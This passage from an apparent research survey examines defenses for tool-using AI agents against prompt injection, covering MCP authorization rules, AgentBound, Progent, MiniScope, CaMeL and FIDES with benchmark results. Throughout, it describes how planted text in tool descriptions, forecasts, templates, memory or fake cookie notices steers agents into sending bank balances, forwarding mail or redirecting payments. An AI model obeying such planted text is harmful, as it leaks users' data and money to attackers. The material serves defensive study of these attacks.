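Only narrow scopes do much to limit what planted text can make an agent do. If the agent's mail token allows reading but not sending, the agent can't use it to forward the inbox, whatever text it has read. But services decide how finely to divide their scopes. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MiniScope* that Slack's standard permission to send messages covers everyone in the workspace, even if the task involves only one channel. They also found six real connectors with more access than they needed.

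Approved lists can be long. Anthropic's connectors directory has more than 950 tool servers, and a company that allowed them all would rely heavily on the directory's checks. A list also needs maintenance, because a server that deserves approval can later be compromised. Postman's official server would have belonged on any sensible list when the worm infected it.

Signing would probably have failed in the same case if the signing key was among the credentials the worm stole. An impostor can also sign its package, but the signature would prove only that the package came from the impostor, which helps a user who knows which publisher to expect.

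The protection pinning gives depends on what the user pins. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a property called tool integrity, under which a tool's definition at every call must be identical to the one the user approved. This would catch a server that rewrites its description after approval, but not a change to its code, like the altered line in postmark-mcp. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have protected postmark-mcp users if the installer checked what it received. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not make that check. Users of a hosted server can't pin its code, because it runs on the operator's machines. Pinning also delays repairs, so anyone who pinned the Apache Doris server before its fix would have kept the flaw.

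### What MCP requires

MCP applies several of these controls to the link between a client and a hosted server. Since at least June 2025, it has required clients to name the server they want to use when they request a token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers must refuse tokens issued for other servers, so a malicious weather server can't use the token it receives to access a mail server that follows this rule.

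Clients are meant to start with limited scopes. If a later request needs more access, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes, and the client can then ask for a new token. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this step-up authorization. The new token covers both the old and new scopes, so that the client keeps the permissions it needs for other work.

As a result, permissions accumulate. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to answer one email and gives it permission to send. On Thursday the same agent, with the same token, looks up the weather. Every call so far may have been properly authorized, but the agent can still send email, which the weather question doesn't require. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from keeping privileges minimal over the whole life of a grant.

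Expiry could counter the accumulation, but the rules on it are looser. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens without specifying a lifetime. It does require regular replacement of the refresh tokens held by public clients, which are applications that can't keep a secret, such as many desktop programs. This makes a stolen refresh token less likely to keep working for months.

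A more serious gap is that MCP doesn't set the scope or lifetime of the second token that a tool server needs to reach a service such as Gmail or Salesforce. The service sets both. Attackers stole tokens of this kind from Drift and Context.ai. MCP requires servers to store tokens securely, but it can't narrow Salesforce's permissions. Its authorization rules also don't cover local servers and are optional for hosted ones.

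### The revision of July 28, 2026

The July revision tightened the rules for how clients deal with authorization servers, the services that issue tokens. An agent with several integrations may use several such servers. An attacker who runs one of them can try to trick the client into sending it a login code issued by a legitimate server. Clients must now check the issuer's name, if the response includes it, before exchanging the code for a token. Model Context Protocol (2026) also states that a client must not reuse its credentials for one authorization server with another.

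Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and concludes that none introduces a fundamentally new idea. That seems right. The refinements make it harder to confuse one issuer with another, but they don't reduce the access a legitimately issued token grants. One of them clarifies that clients should keep earlier scopes when they ask for more, which suits long jobs but fits less well with least privilege.

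The new version drops sessions, a change outside the authorization rules that has caused more concern. Previously, a server could recognize a continuing conversation by a session identifier that the client software attached to each request. Without sessions, any copy of a server can answer any request. To keep track of something, such as a half-finished booking, a server can give the model a handle, a string that the model includes in its next call. The Model Context Protocol maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can read the handle and pass it between tools.

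Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for businesses, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this makes individual developers, rather than the protocol, responsible for enforcing security. Kale warns that a handle is only text in the conversation, so planted instructions could expose it or replace it with another, and that anyone who obtains a valid handle this way has a working credential.

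The headline is too strong, because a handle works as a credential only if the server accepts it without checking whose it is. If a server uses authorization, the client must send an access token with every request, so the server can refuse a handle whose owner doesn't match the token's. But the developer has to write that check. On a server without authorization, the handle may be all that separates one user's data from another's. Kale is therefore right that the revision gives developers more to do, and many haven't done the basic work yet.

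The revision also makes it easier for a company's gateway to block particular tools. Each request must now carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message, so the gateway doesn't have to open every message. The tool's inputs stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers could block all outgoing mail, but it couldn't allow mail to colleagues while blocking mail to strangers.

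### Confining a local server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's app permission system to restrict what local tool servers can do on the user's machine. Each server gets a manifest listing the resources it needs. AgentBound then runs the server in a container (an isolated environment) with only the listed folders and settings, and blocks connections to any address not on the list. The server's developer doesn't have to change the code.

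The researchers used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% needed to make network connections, 79.6% to read environment variables and 74.1% to read files. Many servers have a legitimate reason to use the same resources a thief would want, so the protection depends on specifying which files, variables and addresses they may use. One developer made this point in reply, asking for access only to the variables the server used.

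The paper's abstract reports 80.9% accuracy for the generated manifests, but this figure is based on only 21 developers' answers. The team sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted the manifest as correct, four rejected it, and about three quarters didn't respond. In a separate check on 48 servers, 28 of the generated manifests exactly matched ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would more likely break a tool than expose its user.

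The team first wrote a server that tried to steal a private key, and AgentBound stopped it. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account, AgentBound could stop eight of them and some of the attacks from a ninth. One of the eight was a weather server that secretly changed the address it contacted. AgentBound added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, but the team didn't measure how many ordinary tasks failed under the restrictions.

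In the most instructive failure, the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different server's tool. The container had nothing to block because the time server didn't need to open a file or contact a forbidden address. An integration with almost no authority could still put someone's money at risk by influencing how the agent used other tools.

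### Checking each tool call

Stopping the time server requires a check on the transfer itself. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, a system should check every access to every object. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three popular agent-building toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't authorize individual calls. An agent with a payment tool could pay anyone unless the developer or the payment service adds a check.

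Progent adds such a check between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules about tool names and inputs, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule might permit Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

A second program, an SMT solver, then determines whether each change would give the agent more freedom. A change from policy *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if the new policy allows no call that the old one didn't, or *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but a person or a predefined rule must approve any change that adds a call. Planted text might fool the model that proposes the changes, but the solver compares only the two policies and doesn't process the text.

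Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent cut the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The GPT-4o agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though agents using some other models completed slightly fewer.

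These tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The improvement must therefore have come from the policy-writing model, which usually didn't add the calls the attacker wanted, rather than from the approval step, which has the mathematical guarantee. This is encouraging for careless users, but the main results again depend on a model's judgment. When a person reviewed the policies in a further test, successful attacks fell to zero.

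*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related objection that planted text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax its own rules. The solver can detect the relaxation, but somebody still has to refuse it. The paper also notes that Progent doesn't cover attacks that affect only the agent's written answer, such as one that produces a false summary.

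Progent makes less difference with newer models. Without any defense, Claude Sonnet 4 followed planted instructions in only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. Both benchmarks mostly use fixed attacks, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Another approach is to set the limits before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that fixes a ceiling on access for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Helper agents can receive only part of that access. Planted text arrives too late to change the ceiling. Useful text is also too late to change it, so an agent limited in this way might be unable to finish Alice's to-do list.

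MiniScope sets permissions in groups instead of call by call. It takes the groups from the scopes that services already publish, and treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the least sensitive set of permissions that covers it and asks the user for any that are missing. Zhu and colleagues tested it on computer-generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Commercial language models given the same job found the best set only 70–83% of the time, and open models only 20–34%. MiniScope added at most about 7% to the running time.

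MiniScope's evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks it stopped. By design, MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a permission the user has granted. There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions for a task. For example, an agent could find the destination of Thursday's trip in either the calendar or the airline's email, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope chooses by assigning costs to permissions, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. In such cases, somebody has to decide which data are more sensitive before a formula can apply that decision.

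Other recent designs narrow access as the agent works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the task. The paper warns that this wording can be ambiguous. It argues that researchers should report wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Few comparisons can cover all of these yet, because each system is tested differently.

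### Asking the user

Most of these systems ask a person when the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed. Zhu and colleagues found that, in late 2025, products differed widely in how often they asked. Claude showed the user every call to a custom tool server. Codex asked only about riskier operations, such as using the network. Connectors for services like Gmail asked once, when the user set them up, and agents that people built themselves often didn't ask at all.

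To estimate the burden, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests with four types of user. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type. These percentages measure how often the system asked, not acceptance, and no real people took part. One simulated user always chose "always allow" and saw no more prompts after the first few requests.

There is much less evidence on how often real people accept without reading. One participant in Song and colleagues' study admitted doing this, and Invariant Labs only suspects that it is common, so neither source supports a general rate.

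There is good reason to expect users to accept prompts out of habit. Nearly every prompt concerns a legitimate action, so a user who always accepts is nearly always right and saves time. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely apply it correctly, but frequent prompts encourage people to accept without reading. Asking less often should help. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy changes were expansions that needed approval, so a user would have more reason to read each one.

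However carefully users read an approval prompt, they can review only what it shows. The postmark-mcp server, for example, added its hidden recipient after the agent had made the call, so a prompt shown before the call would not have included it.

### Splitting one agent into two

Owners can also limit how integrations influence each other by dividing them between agents that don't share a context. If one agent has weather, web search, calendar, mail and bank integrations, there are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs in which one integration might steer another. Putting two of the integrations in one agent and three in another reduces the total to 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8.

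| Arrangement | Ordered pairs that share a context | Integrations that could steer the bank tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five together | 20 | Weather, web search, calendar, mail |
| Weather and web search; calendar, mail and bank | 8 | Calendar, mail |
| Weather and bank; web search, calendar and mail | 8 | Weather |
| Bank alone; the other four together | 12 | None |

The number of pairs is a poor guide to the best split. Putting the bank tool in its own agent leaves 12 pairs, more than either of the two-and-three splits, but it protects the bank account best. It still leaves the mailbox exposed to text from web search, so a user who cares more about private messages might choose a different split. Noyan suggests prohibiting certain combinations of permissions, and a company could use such a rule to keep web search and payments apart.

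The user loses some of the convenience that made the agent attractive. With the calendar and the weather tool in different agents, answering the question about Thursday's raincoat means asking one agent where the trip is going, then typing "Lisbon" into the other. Paying an invoice that arrived by email takes more work. Copying the amount and account number by hand is fairly safe if the invoice is genuine, but pasting the whole email into the bank agent would include any planted instructions.

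Shi and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of the trade-off. The team built a system in which one agent coordinated six specialists, for jobs such as banking, travel and web browsing. Even without Progent, planted instructions succeeded slightly less often than in single-agent systems, but the agents also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The separation was only partial, because the coordinator still passed work between the specialists.

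Splitting integrations between two agents fails if both can use the same broad token. Suppose the web search agent can run commands, and its machine holds a token that opens the user's mail and files. Text planted on a web page could then get that agent to open the mailbox, even though it has no mail integration. Anyone who stole the token from either agent would get the same access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies a wider version of this problem, in which permissions that look reasonable for each of a company's agents are more dangerous in combination. Each agent therefore needs its own token, with only the scopes for its own integrations.

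Shared memory undoes the split more slowly. If the web search agent saves a note containing planted instructions and the mail agent later loads it, the instructions reach the mail agent even though the two agents never ran together. Radware's ZombieAgent demonstration used ChatGPT's memory to affect later conversations in much the same way. If both agents can read and write the same memory, text from any of the five integrations can eventually reach the context of any other, which brings the number of pairs back to 20.

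## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted text

An agent that answers email has to read and send messages, so its token must allow both. If a stranger's message gets the agent to forward the inbox, the agent is misusing access it needs, and a narrower token would have kept it from doing its job. Sandboxes also have this problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can still send out sensitive data in a plausible email.

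Some newer designs therefore assume that instructions planted in outside text will sometimes fool a model, and use ordinary software to limit how that text can affect the agent's actions.

### A plan written before the agent reads anything

The best-known of these designs is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to give planning and reading to two separate models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles a request:

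1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no content from outside. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model doesn't see the results.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model that has no tools. It stores the answer as a value for later steps.
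4. The interpreter keeps a record for each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the inputs and their records, then allows or denies the call.

The fixed plan and the policy stop different attacks. Suppose the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Planted instructions in a calendar entry can't add a second email, because the plan contains only one. But if the plan looks up the boss's address in an untrusted document, planted text could supply the attacker's address without changing the plan. The policy can catch this, because the address came from an untrusted source and its owner isn't permitted to read the schedule.

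### The weather server and the bank again

Nobody seems to have published a test of Croce and South's weather-and-bank attack against CaMeL, but CaMeL's rules make the outcome fairly predictable.

Suppose first that the planted instructions are in the forecast. The user has asked only about the weather, so the plan contains a call to the forecast tool and a step in which the reading model summarizes the result. The instructions could corrupt the summary, but they can't add a call to the bank, so the agent never fetches the balance.

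The actual experiment is harder for CaMeL because the instructions came in a prompt template that the user called up. An application could easily treat the template as part of the user's request, which CaMeL trusts. The planning model would then read the attacker's text and might write a plan that fetches the balance and passes it to the weather server's sending tool. The interpreter would probably allow fetching the balance, since that only reads the user's own data. But the policy would block sending it to an outside web address, which isn't among the balance's permitted readers, perhaps only the user and the bank.

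In this version, the record of permitted readers is the only remaining protection. It works only if someone has marked the bank's data as private and written a policy for the sending tool. The application could treat the template as untrusted text, but then legitimate templates would stop working too, because templates exist to give the agent instructions.

A user who actually wanted taxi advice based on their balance could still get it. The plan would read both the forecast and the balance and send the answer only to the user.

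### FIDES and the cost of reading

A CaMeL plan can contain branches, but the planning model can't revise it after seeing a result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a more flexible system, Microsoft's FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The FIDES planner works one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop, while other software labels the data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it.

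When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the data is, and only people allowed to read all of the data may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent reads one email that Alex shares with Priya and another that Alex shares with Marco. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, because {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent must therefore ask before sending the reply to Marco, even though nobody has attacked it.

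FIDES stores untrusted results under variable names, so the planner can pass an email to another tool without reading it. The planner can also send a narrow question, such as whether the email requests a meeting, to a model that reads the email but has no tools. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong, but it can't carry planted instructions. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its whole context then counts as untrusted.

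Two basic rules use these labels. One requires a trusted context for consequential actions, such as payments, and the other allows data to go only to its permitted readers. If the weather agent opened a forecast with planted instructions, it might fetch the bank balance, but either rule would block the transfer.

The prompt template would be more dangerous under Microsoft's sample policy for sending messages than under a strict CaMeL policy. Microsoft's policy allows a message if the context is trusted *or* all the recipients may read the content, which lets users share their own private data when they choose to. But if the application treated the weather server's template as the user's own words, the context would still count as trusted, and a policy of this kind would allow the agent to send the balance.

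### Patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs, most of which keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. CaMeL is an example of one of these patterns, code-then-execute.

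| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker's text can still do | Useful work it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | Returning tool results to the model | Nothing through tool results | Tasks whose next step depends on a result |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls outside a fixed plan | Change the wording of a planned email | Following steps found in a document |
| Map-reduce | Passing free text from separately read documents to the model that acts | Get the wrong file counted as an invoice | Comparing documents in detail |
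| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the planner | Corrupt a value the planner passes on unseen | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | Actions outside a program written in advance | Change values the program uses | Tasks too open-ended to program in advance |
| Context minimization | Keeping the user's prompt after it has selected an action | Affect which action the model selects | Replies that depend on details of the prompt |

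A customer service chatbot that only needs to find an order or open a settings page can use an action selector and lose very little, but these restrictions would defeat much of the purpose of a personal assistant that handles whatever arrives in the mailbox.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler and requires no labels. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as deleting files.

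In Meta's examples, each choice restricts the agent in a different way. A travel assistant may read the web and the user's private details, but it must ask before booking anything. A research agent may browse and fill in forms freely, but it must not have access to private data. A coding agent may change a company's internal systems if it reads only material from trusted authors, so it couldn't look up an error message on a public forum. Meta admits that the rule is awkward for background jobs, where there may be nobody available to approve an action.

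An agent with a bank connection and an untrusted weather server that can send data has all three properties. The rule would therefore require supervision, but approval prompts did not prevent the transfer in Croce and South's set-up. Meta lists blind confirmation among the failures still possible under the rule.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. With GPT-4o and no defense, 152 planted instructions succeeded. FIDES reduced that number to 21 without policy checks and to zero with them.

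The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers marked every field in which the benchmark plants an attack as untrusted, so the policies were unlikely to miss one. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents still completed with the policies in place, when not under attack, is more informative.

| AgentDojo tasks | No defense | Policy checks alone | FIDES with policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
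| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Storing untrusted text in variables recovered some of the tasks that policy checks alone had blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Better models can't recover every task, because many of the banking failures were by design. In those tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

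According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's own AgentDojo results show that it stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues put the loss in task performance from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. But they think the usual comparison is unfair, because it lets the undefended agent take any action without asking. Real products often require approval for consequential actions. When Kolluri and colleagues applied that requirement to an ordinary agent using o3-mini, it completed 24.3% of tasks without a person's help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

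*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements of CaMeL. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated them as a trusted request. Splitting integrations between agents can therefore undo CaMeL's protection if a coordinator passes text between them. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, reduced successful attacks to zero by sending such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't see.

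Individual models differed widely from the average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task success rate of the two stronger models by an average of 13.4 percentage points. A company using them would thus complete about 13 fewer tasks in every 100 to prevent attacks that rarely or never worked in the attack test.

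That trade-off would not be worthwhile if real attackers used only the benchmark's attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed where those failed. Such attacks occasionally succeeded in Anthropic's July tests. CaMeL's drawbacks are therefore easier to justify for an agent that can make large payments than for one that sorts newsletters.

### Tasks that change along the way

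AgentDojo also favors designs that plan in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026; not the Li team that searched the code of tool servers) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a new plan partway through. Costa and colleagues' classification implies a higher figure, with about 20 tasks that depend on what the agent finds, but a plan with branches can probably handle many of those.

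All 60 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. With two filters, the agent could complete almost nothing because the filters couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Progent, which had preserved most tasks on AgentDojo, had trouble setting accurate permissions for a larger collection of tools. Li and colleagues judged none of the nine defenses they compared ready for real use.

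That comparison used GPT-4o, and stronger models generally lose less performance under CaMeL. But even a perfect planner can't include a step in its plan if the need for that step only becomes clear later.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face an extreme form of this problem, because any click may open an unexpected window. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for the situations it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines of code, about four times as long as CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

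Foerster and colleagues report that this approach kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. The 57% is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the defense. With the defense, it completed 62 of them when allowed five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. A user who runs a task only once can expect a success rate closer to 28%.

Token use also depends on the design. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planner again at every step.

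### Fewer questions for the user

PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, makes the planner aware of the security rules so that it can avoid breaking them by accident. For example, the planner must justify opening an untrusted email before doing so. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, nine percentage points more than FIDES.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If Alice's emailed to-do list had ten items, the user could approve the email once rather than answer ten prompts. This is convenient if the email is genuine, but if it contains an eleventh item in small print, a careless user approves that too and gets no later prompt at which to notice it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safer prompt to future work.

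CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, tries to find problems before the agent runs its plan. It converts the plan into a simplified map of every path it could take and checks each path against the rules. One rule might require approval before a security agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path leaves out the approval, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan before the agent calls any tools. The method can't check facts that emerge only while the plan runs, so CaMeL's ordinary policies still apply.

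### Filters and trained resistance

Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions, or add a filter that looks for them in incoming text. Neither method needs a fixed plan or a label for every data source, and the agent can still change course. These methods can work very well in tests, as Anthropic's browser safeguards did.

But these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. Kolluri and colleagues cite tests in which adaptive attackers got past more than a dozen defenses of this kind.

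CaMeL and FIDES offer a stronger guarantee, but only for the actions their policies cover and only if the labels are correct. Developers can combine the two approaches. A resistant model is less likely to propose a harmful call, and a policy can block the call if the model proposes it anyway.

### The first products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls the feature experimental. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to label the results from GitHub's tool server and to build experimental support into Copilot CLI, a command-line agent.

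These labels should stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated with a Pac-Man repository. The issue in the public repository counts as untrusted and the contents of the private repositories count as private. An agent that has read both isn't allowed to post to a public page. According to Microsoft's latest account, however, Copilot CLI enforced policies for only some of GitHub's tools and didn't yet support other tool servers.

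The Agent Framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. This default could be a problem for minor integrations, because developers are probably more likely to forget to label a weather tool than a mailbox. Instructions planted in a forecast could then get past the checks meant to stop them. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would also block more legitimate actions until someone added the labels.

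### What these designs don't cover

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the tools themselves are not malicious. They can't control what a malicious server does on its own, such as when postmark-mcp added a hidden recipient, or stop a thief who uses a stolen access token without the agent. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude poisoned tool descriptions, because the planner has to rely on the descriptions to determine what its tools do.

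People can also write the wrong policy or choose the wrong label. GitHub's server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted, which is usually reasonable. But a contractor with access to a private repository could plant instructions there that the agent would treat as safe.

False information can do harm even if it contains no instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice, and a criminal has replaced the account number. The agent follows its plan to read the invoice and pay it, so the money goes to the criminal. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies would block the payment, because it forbids transfers whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would also block payment of every genuine emailed invoice, so someone would have to approve each one or keep a list of known suppliers.

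Foerster and colleagues found a similar weakness, which they call branch steering, in their computer-using agent. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but some versions of the attack got past both.
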